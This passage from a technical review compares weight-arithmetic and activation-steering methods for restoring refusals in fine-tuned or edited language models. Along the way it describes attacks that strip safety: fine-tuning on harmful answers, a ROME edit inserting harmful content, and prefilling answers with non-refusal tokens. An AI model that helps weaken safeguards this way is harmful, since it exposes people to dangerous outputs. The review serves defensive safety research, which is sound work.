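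The measurements don't fully support that inference. HEx-PHI consists of requests, so the loss on it presumably reflects how well a model predicts the requests, not whether it would refuse them. In the same study, fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 0% to 21.4%. The loss hardly changed even though the model refused less often, so it is a doubtful measure of safety. The Llama 3 model's average loss on harmful content was 8.54 before fine-tuning and 8.09 after. If these are averages per token, they are strangely high for plain English requests, roughly equivalent to choosing among several thousand equally likely tokens each time.

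The restoration results are better evidence. Bach and colleagues changed the fine-tuned weights so as to raise the loss on harmful examples, while allowing the loss on ordinary examples to rise by at most about 0.1. They estimated the curvature of the ordinary loss to find directions that would do little damage. On 382 AdvBench requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama 3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen 2.5, and from 21.4% to 0% for Llama 2. (Untreated Llama 2 also scored 0%, which is another sign that the 19.81% in the Safety Arithmetic paper is unusually high.)

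However, the restored refusals were fragile. When Bach and colleagues began Llama 3.1's answers with four tokens that were not part of a refusal, the restored model completed 63.0% of them harmfully. The rate was 78.4% for the fine-tuned model without restoration and 47.4% for the original. Hazra and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models only with direct questions, so those models may have the same weakness despite their low rates of harmful answers.

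Both later studies restored safety by further optimisation, and every model in them had safety training to begin with. Their findings make it plausible that a modest change to the weights could restore LlamaMath's safety, but they don't explain the results on WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca.

### How a single edit changes a model

Editing is a much smaller intervention than fine-tuning. Hazra and colleagues used ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately and ends by multiplying it by a matrix W. ROME treats this matrix as a memory that returns a value for every key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the procedure with an edit that changes a model's answer from France to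 England:

1. Run the model on the fact and record the input to W at the last token of the subject. This is the key, k.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value v that makes the model answer "England" when v replaces the output of W.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.

The matrix Δ has rank one, which means that it is the product of one column and one row. It can take the form

Δ = (v − Wk) rᵀ

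where r is a list of numbers with r · k = 1. Multiplying out shows that the edited matrix turns k into v. It also shows why an edit can have side effects. For any other input x, the output changes by (r · x) times the same column, v − Wk, so every input that overlaps with r gets a share of the edit. ROME chooses r to keep this overlap small for typical inputs, but inputs that resemble the key will still feel it.

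The original paper presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale. ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so teaching a model that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle does not teach it that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark.

In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra and colleagues used ROME to insert the answer to a single harmful question into the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then asked it other questions on the same topic. The share of unethical answers rose from about 28% to 59% on average across the six topics of NicheHazardQA, and from 35% to 74% for weapons technology. On questions from the other topics, the average rose only from about 31% to 34%. This fits the formula, since questions on one topic are likely to produce similar keys. MMLU scores changed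 by no more than 0.3 points, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed the damage.

The same kind of edit did less harm to other models, raising the average share of unethical answers from 30.0% to 32.8% in Mistral's chat model and from 16.2% to 24.2% in Google's Gemma. The paper emphasises the share of questions whose answers went from ethical to unethical, which was 13% for Mistral, but this leaves out answers that changed the other way. The measurements are also noisy. Unedited Llama 2 gave unethical answers to 19.5% of the questions on conspiracy theories in one experiment and 33.3% in another.

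Those edits contained harmful material, so a loss of safety is not very surprising. Harmless edits matter more to anyone who wants to keep a model up to date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAME* that a sequence of edits can make a model less safe whether the new knowledge is benign or malicious. To test Safety Arithmetic, Hazra and colleagues compiled NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 edits that look harmless but could accidentally weaken a model's safety.

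### Repairing edited models

For edited models, Hazra and colleagues restrict Harm Direction Removal with a mask m, a list with one entry per weight. The entry is 1 for weights in the edited layer and the layers directly before and after it, and 0 everywhere else:

θ(repaired) = θ(edited) − λ · m · τ(harm, trimmed)

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so the mask covers about 9% of the layers' weights. If the largest entries of the harm vector are spread evenly, the subtraction changes only about 1% of the weights, a tenth of what it changes in a chat model. One also has to know which layer to repair. The developer who made the edit knows, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how others could use the rank-one pattern of a ROME edit to find the layer.

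The table compares results, in percent, for edited models and unedited Llama 2. "Unintentional" edits come from NoIntentEdit, and "intentional" edits insert harmful content.

| | Unedited, untreated | Edited, untreated | Edited, both stages | Unedited, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, unintentional edits | 19.81 | 25.19 | 5.96 | 6.15 |
| HarmfulQA, unintentional edits | 23.99 | 25.18 | 1.12 | 6.8 |
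| NicheHazardQA, intentional edits | 31.6 | 46.90 | 3.05 | 5.7 |

The harmless edits raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, by about five percentage points on AdvBench and one on HarmfulQA. By this paper's measurements, then, Llama 2 was already giving most of the harmful answers that the treatment removed before it was edited, so the doubts about its starting rate matter just as much here. The intentional edits raised the rate by 15 points on NicheHazardQA, and the treatment lowered it by far more than that, although the harm vector was derived from those same questions.

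On HarmfulQA, Harm Direction Removal alone cut the share of questions that drew harmful answers from about 25% to 1.60% in the edited model, but only to 8.97% in unedited Llama 2. The stage can change every layer of the unedited model, and it changed only a tenth as many weights in the edited one. The paper does not explain why the smaller change prevented more of the harmful answers.

Undoing the edit completely would only bring the rate back to 24%, so removing the edit's effects can't be the reason. Perhaps subtracting the harm vector in the other 29 layers is counterproductive, and the whole-model version would do better with a mask too. Or the subtraction may have been stronger in the edited model, with a larger λ or less trimming. Hazra and colleagues released separate notebooks for edited models, so the settings could well differ.

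Another possibility is that concentrating the change in three neighbouring layers damages the model, and that GPT-4 labels the resulting nonsense "not harmful". The AdvBench results count equally against this and the first two explanations. A better-placed subtraction, a stronger one, or a model that wrote nonsense should have led to fewer harmful answers there too, but after both stages the edited model gave 31 out of 520 and the unedited one gave 32. Something specific to HarmfulQA may be involved, such as a different prompt or sample of questions.

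Applying the masked subtraction to unedited Llama 2 with the same λ would show whether the mask or the edit is responsible. The paper reports no general-ability scores for edited models after treatment, so the answers could be nonsense. Reading a few dozen of them would show whether they are.

Safety Arithmetic does not report whether the edited models still know the edited fact after treatment. This is a serious gap, because the subtraction changes the same layer that holds the edit. If a model forgets the fact, the edit no longer serves its purpose, and the developer could have recovered the original model exactly by subtracting the edit's weight change, Δ. Asking each treated model the question its edit was meant to answer would show whether it still knows the fact.

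## Other ways to restore safety by arithmetic on weights

Harm Direction Removal is one of several methods that repair a model by adding numbers to its weights. The most similar one, RESTA, came out a few months earlier, in February 2024, and is the main baseline for most of the later methods.

### RESTA and the harm vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues make a harmful copy in the same way, but they subtract it from the chat model and call the result a safety vector:

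δ(safe) = θ(chat model) − θ(harmful copy) = −τ(harm)

RESTA adds this vector, times a number γ, to a fine-tuned model:

θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γ · δ(safe) = θ(fine-tuned) − γ · τ(harm)

RESTA is Harm Direction Removal without the trimming and with a smaller multiplier, 0.5 instead of the 2 to 3 used in Safety Arithmetic. If the entries of the harm vector followed a bell curve, Safety Arithmetic would move a model's weights 2.6 to 4 times as far as RESTA does, even after trimming.

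RESTA has an optional extra step called DARE, for "drop and rescale", which is applied to the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, not to the safety vector. DARE sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p at 0.3, the value used here, a change of 0.07 has a 30% chance of becoming zero and a 70% chance of becoming 0.10, so its average is still 0.07. This is meant to leave fewer changes that work against the safety vector.

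To test the method, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on five datasets, which covered instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics. After parameter-efficient fine-tuning with LoRA, the models gave harmful answers to 33.57% of the questions on average, and RESTA with DARE lowered this to 12.17%. After full fine-tuning, it lowered the rate from 22.16% to 4.34%. DARE contributed little, since RESTA alone lowered the rates to 13.22% after LoRA and 4.68% after full fine-tuning. The original chat model's rate was 2.18%.

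The harmful copy was trained on 100 of CatQA's questions, but this overlap can't explain the whole improvement. The average rate of harmful answers on HarmfulQA, AdvBench and DangerousQA also fell, from 18.6% to 5.1% for the LoRA models and from 9.2% to about 1.6% for the fully fine-tuned models. The improvement carried over only partly to other languages. On the Chinese version of CatQA, the LoRA models still gave harmful answers to 37.8% of the questions, down from 55.1%.

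RESTA without DARE lowered scores on the fine-tuned tasks by an average of 2.41% of their value after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. Most of the 2.41% comes from the coding test, where the repaired model solved 24 of 164 problems instead of 26. Adding DARE gave the best safety results but increased the losses to about 2.7% and 1.1%.

These results are further evidence that the untrimmed vector failed on chat models in the Safety Arithmetic paper because of poor settings.

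### Two attempts at a cleaner vector

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, object that task arithmetic is unstable. Small differences in training give different vectors, and a vector that restores safety in one model may fail in another. In their tests, RESTA raised a medical model's rate of harmful answers from 8.3% to 23.3%.

Their first remedy changes how the harmful copy learns. Arithmetic on weights assumes that effects add up, so that half a vector has half the effect, but in a real network this is only roughly true. EnchTable therefore trains the copy on a straight-line approximation of the model:

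f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) · ∇f(x; θ)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x with weights θ, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Under this approximation, the effects of weight changes add exactly.

The second remedy scales the safety vector to fit the model it will repair. EnchTable sets the safety vector's length to a tenth of the length of the fine-tuned model's task vector. It then multiplies each layer's part of the safety vector by e^(−s), where s measures how much the main directions of the two vectors overlap in that layer. A layer's part is unchanged when there is no overlap and shrinks to 37% when s is 1.

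The table gives results for three models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The EnchTable row is for a version that changes only the MLP blocks in the middle layers.

| | Code: harmful / score | Mathematics: harmful / score | Medicine: harmful / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80.2% / 67.4% | 47.1% / 59.7% | 8.3% / 73.7% |
| RESTA | 2.0% / 61.6% | 4.2% / 44.3% | 23.3% / 61.7% |
| EnchTable | 1.9% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 59.6% | 0.2% / 73.8% |

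EnchTable's main advantage on code and mathematics is that it preserves more of the model's skill. Its safety advantage over RESTA depends on the model. On a coding model based on Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful answers was 5.6% with RESTA and 5.4% with EnchTable. On a Mistral-based model, RESTA barely lowered the rate, while EnchTable cut it from 64.8% to 15.0%.

It is less clear why EnchTable works. When Wu and colleagues added the new vector to the code model without scaling it, the model behaved as if untreated, with 80.6% harmful answers and an unchanged coding score. The vector was probably tiny. If so, the scaling step, which was meant to limit interference, mostly made the vector bigger. When they used scaling but trained the vector in the ordinary way, 63.7% of answers were harmful. RESTA's vector also comes from ordinary training, but with it only 2.0% of the same model's answers were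 harmful, so choosing the right strength may matter as much as the straight-line approximation.

For Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, the trouble with RESTA is that its vector mixes safety with changes that suppress general abilities. They try to keep only the safety part, which they believe occupies a small number of directions:

1. Run the aligned chat model on 128 harmful questions with its own refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
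2. Find the directions that account for most of these outputs. Keep enough of them to retain a chosen share of the information, measured by entropy, so that a layer with more spread-out outputs keeps more directions.
3. Project the safety vector onto those directions, giving extra weight to the strongest, and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to sort news articles, LSSF raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA reached only 51% refusals and cut accuracy to 69%. On a second sorting task, LSSF reached 100% refusals with 64% accuracy, while RESTA reached 33% refusals and cut accuracy from 63% to 25%. A different multiplier would probably not have fixed this, because RESTA did worse on both safety and accuracy. With Qwen2.5 on the news task, however, the two methods were almost tied,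 with refusal rates of 99% and 100% and the same accuracy.

The procedure does not compare refusals with ordinary text. It keeps the strongest directions in the model's outputs during refusals, and some of these presumably serve grammar or politeness. The accuracy scores show that the projection removes much of what hurts performance on these tasks, but they do not show that what remains is purely about safety.

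### Repairs without a harmful copy

Training a harmful copy takes harmful data and produces a model that nobody should release. Safe LoRA (2024) avoids training one by comparing the aligned chat model with the pretrained model it came from. The difference between their weights in each layer defines a safety subspace, the directions in which alignment training moved the model. If a layer's fine-tuning update points too far away from this subspace, Safe LoRA replaces it with its projection onto the subspace. For example, if the subspace were the first axis, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, note that the method requires no training or data.

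The part of the update that Safe LoRA discards can include the new skill. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA cut the mathematics model's score from 59.7% to 3.0% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 47.1% to 57.6%. That model is built on the pretrained Llama 3, so undoing its fine-tuning probably moved it back towards a model that had never been trained to refuse. Safe LoRA did much better on a chat model fine-tuned with LoRA, the situation it was designed for. It lowered that model's rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 2.7%, compared with 5.1% for EnchTable, and the coding score fell only from 60.1% to 58.6%. RESTA had no effect on that model.

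An even simpler repair is to merge the fine-tuned model with its original by taking a weighted average:

θ(merged) = (1 − w) · θ(original) + w · θ(fine-tuned) = θ(original) + w · τ(task)

The second form shows that merging shrinks the whole task vector. With w at 0.5, half of every change remains, whether it encodes the new skill or the loss of safety. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if the model regains its refusals faster than it loses the skill. Earlier studies that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite found that task accuracy rises steadily as the weights move from the original model to the fine-tuned one, so a merged model should keep part of what it learned. But merging moves the model no further back than its original, so it does not help a model like EvolCodeAlpaca, whose original had no safety training.

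### A comparison on the same models

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared RESTA, EnchTable, Safe LoRA and another projection method, Safe Delta, on the same models. The researchers also tested their own method, and two of them had worked on EnchTable. Their test is harder than most earlier tests because it includes users who deliberately fine-tune a model on harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to a set of harmful requests for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model after full fine-tuning. The last two columns are for a model trained on 500 harmful examples mixed with mathematics problems.

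| | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples | Mixed data: safe | Mixed data: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 18 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 40 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 21 | 43 |
| EnchTable | 100 | 16 | 10 | 22 | 43 |
| Safe LoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 92 | 33 |
| Safe Delta | 18 | 12 | 15 | 98 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

RESTA and EnchTable repaired the model trained on 100 harmful examples but failed on the others. The three sets of harmful examples came from different sources, so size may not be the only reason the results differed. When Li and colleagues increased RESTA's multiplier, the share of safe responses after training on 500 harmful examples rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the same multipliers cut a harmlessly fine-tuned model's score on summarising dialogues from 50.4% to 6.3%.

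The projection methods gave high safety on the mixed data, but Safe Delta destroyed the model's mathematical ability. On the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, both projection methods reached at least 99% safety on the same mixture and raised the mathematics score.

TRACE replaces the harm vector with a patch that it learns by training. It fine-tunes a model step by step on harmful and ordinary data, and after each step it trains the patch to restore refusals without making ordinary answers worse. The patch is a small set of weight changes that a developer can add to any model fine-tuned from the same original. Preparing it took about 21 minutes, compared with just over two for RESTA's vector. When Li and colleagues trained the patch only on the final, most damaged state, the patched model gave 9% safe responses instead of 100%. Methods that derive their vector from a single harmful copy may have the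 same weakness, though they calculate the vector by subtraction instead of training it.

TRACE trained its patch to answer every harmful question with the same fixed refusal, and Li and colleagues left the problem of over-refusal to future work. The comparison doesn't include Safety Arithmetic, LSSF or plain merging.

### Using directions from hidden states

Rank-One Safety Injection (Abu Shairah et al., August 2025) combines the ideas behind Safety Arithmetic's two stages. It finds a direction in the hidden states and writes it permanently into the weights, so running the model requires no special software.

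The method uses 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. Subtracting the average hidden state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction that, in an aligned model, points towards refusal. Call this direction s, scaled to length 1. Every matrix W that adds its output to the hidden state then becomes

W(new) = W + α · s · w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, the output changes by α(w̄ · x) times s, and w̄ · x is simply the average entry of the original output Wx. The push towards refusal therefore varies with the input, and it reverses whenever that average is negative. Safe-Align, by contrast, adds the same vector every time.

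Across nine chat models, the injection changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.6 points. It raised the share of CatQA's harmful questions that Yi-6B-Chat refused from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of ordinary instructions the model followed fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. That second share fell more for the smallest model, from 98.6% to 91.4%. Llama 2 had little room to improve because it already refused 99.8% of the harmful questions. This is further reason to doubt the high rates of harmful answers that the Safety Arithmetic paper reports for it before any intervention.

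Results on the Dolphin models, whose developers trained them to ignore safety, may help explain why Safe-Align alone made WizardMath less safe. A direction extracted from the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model without a system prompt lowered its refusals from 50.0% to 33.6%. When Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted the direction with a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, refusals rose to 86.0%, even though they removed the prompt for the test. This supports the idea that a model without refusals gives a meaningless safety vector, and it suggests trying a similar prompt when extracting the vector for Safe-Align.

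Some of the authors of Safety Arithmetic have since used its two stages separately. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, keep the subtraction of a trimmed harm vector but replace Safe-Align with a reward model, a second language model that helps choose each word:

probability of the next word ∝ p(repaired model) × p(reward model)^(1/β)

A smaller β gives the reward model more influence. It learned from pairs of answers compared on sensitivity, empathy, truthfulness, helpfulness and being non-judgmental.

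In tests with a Mistral model on NicheHazardQA, ProSocialAlign scored 0.681 and Safety Arithmetic 0.453. The score is the average of an answer's marks for the five qualities, weighted by how much the user is supposed to care about each one. It doesn't measure how often the model gave harmful answers, so a short, cold refusal could be perfectly safe and still score badly. The scoring also favours ProSocialAlign, because the models that gave the marks had supplied the preferences for training its reward model. Subtracting the harm vector without Safe-Align scored 0.594, so adding Safe-Align seems to have made the answers less warm or less helpful. Attack success rates are more relevant to safety, and Banerjee and colleagues report that ProSocialAlign had the lowest of the methods they tested.

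*SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reuses Safe-Align, the stage of Safety Arithmetic that steers activations. It adds two in-context vectors to the hidden states, one for safety and one for correct mathematics, and then restores each state's original length. Basu, Mitra and colleagues also wrote about 1,900 arithmetic problems with harmful stories, which a model should solve without repeating the harmful content. On a mathematics model based on Llama 3.1, SafeMath raised accuracy from 84.9% to 89.8%. In a sample of 200 problems, human judges rated 50% of the answers safe, up from 40.5%.

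The same experiment shows how sensitive Safe-Align is to its setup. Basu and colleagues included Safety Arithmetic as a baseline, apparently using only the in-context vector, and accuracy dropped to 64.1%. SafeMath's own safety vector, added at a strength of 0.01, raised accuracy to 88.0%. The two methods do nearly the same thing, so the difference must come from the strength or from the examples used to build the vectors. Basu and colleagues searched for the best strengths for SafeMath but don't describe a similar search for the baseline.

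### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have before starting. "Original weights" here means the weights of the model before fine-tuning.

| | Harmful copy | Original weights | Change at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm Direction Removal, RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRACE | Yes, made during training | Yes | No |
| Safe LoRA | No | Yes, and the pretrained model's | No |
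| Merging with the original | No | Yes | No |
| Rank-One Safety Injection | No | No | No |
| Safe-Align, SafeMath | No | No | Yes |
| ProSocialAlign | Yes | Yes | Yes, a second model |

Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model and can't get the original could use only Rank-One Safety Injection, Safe-Align or SafeMath. If the model also no longer refuses harmful requests, the Dolphin results suggest extracting the direction with a system prompt that asks the model to refuse them.
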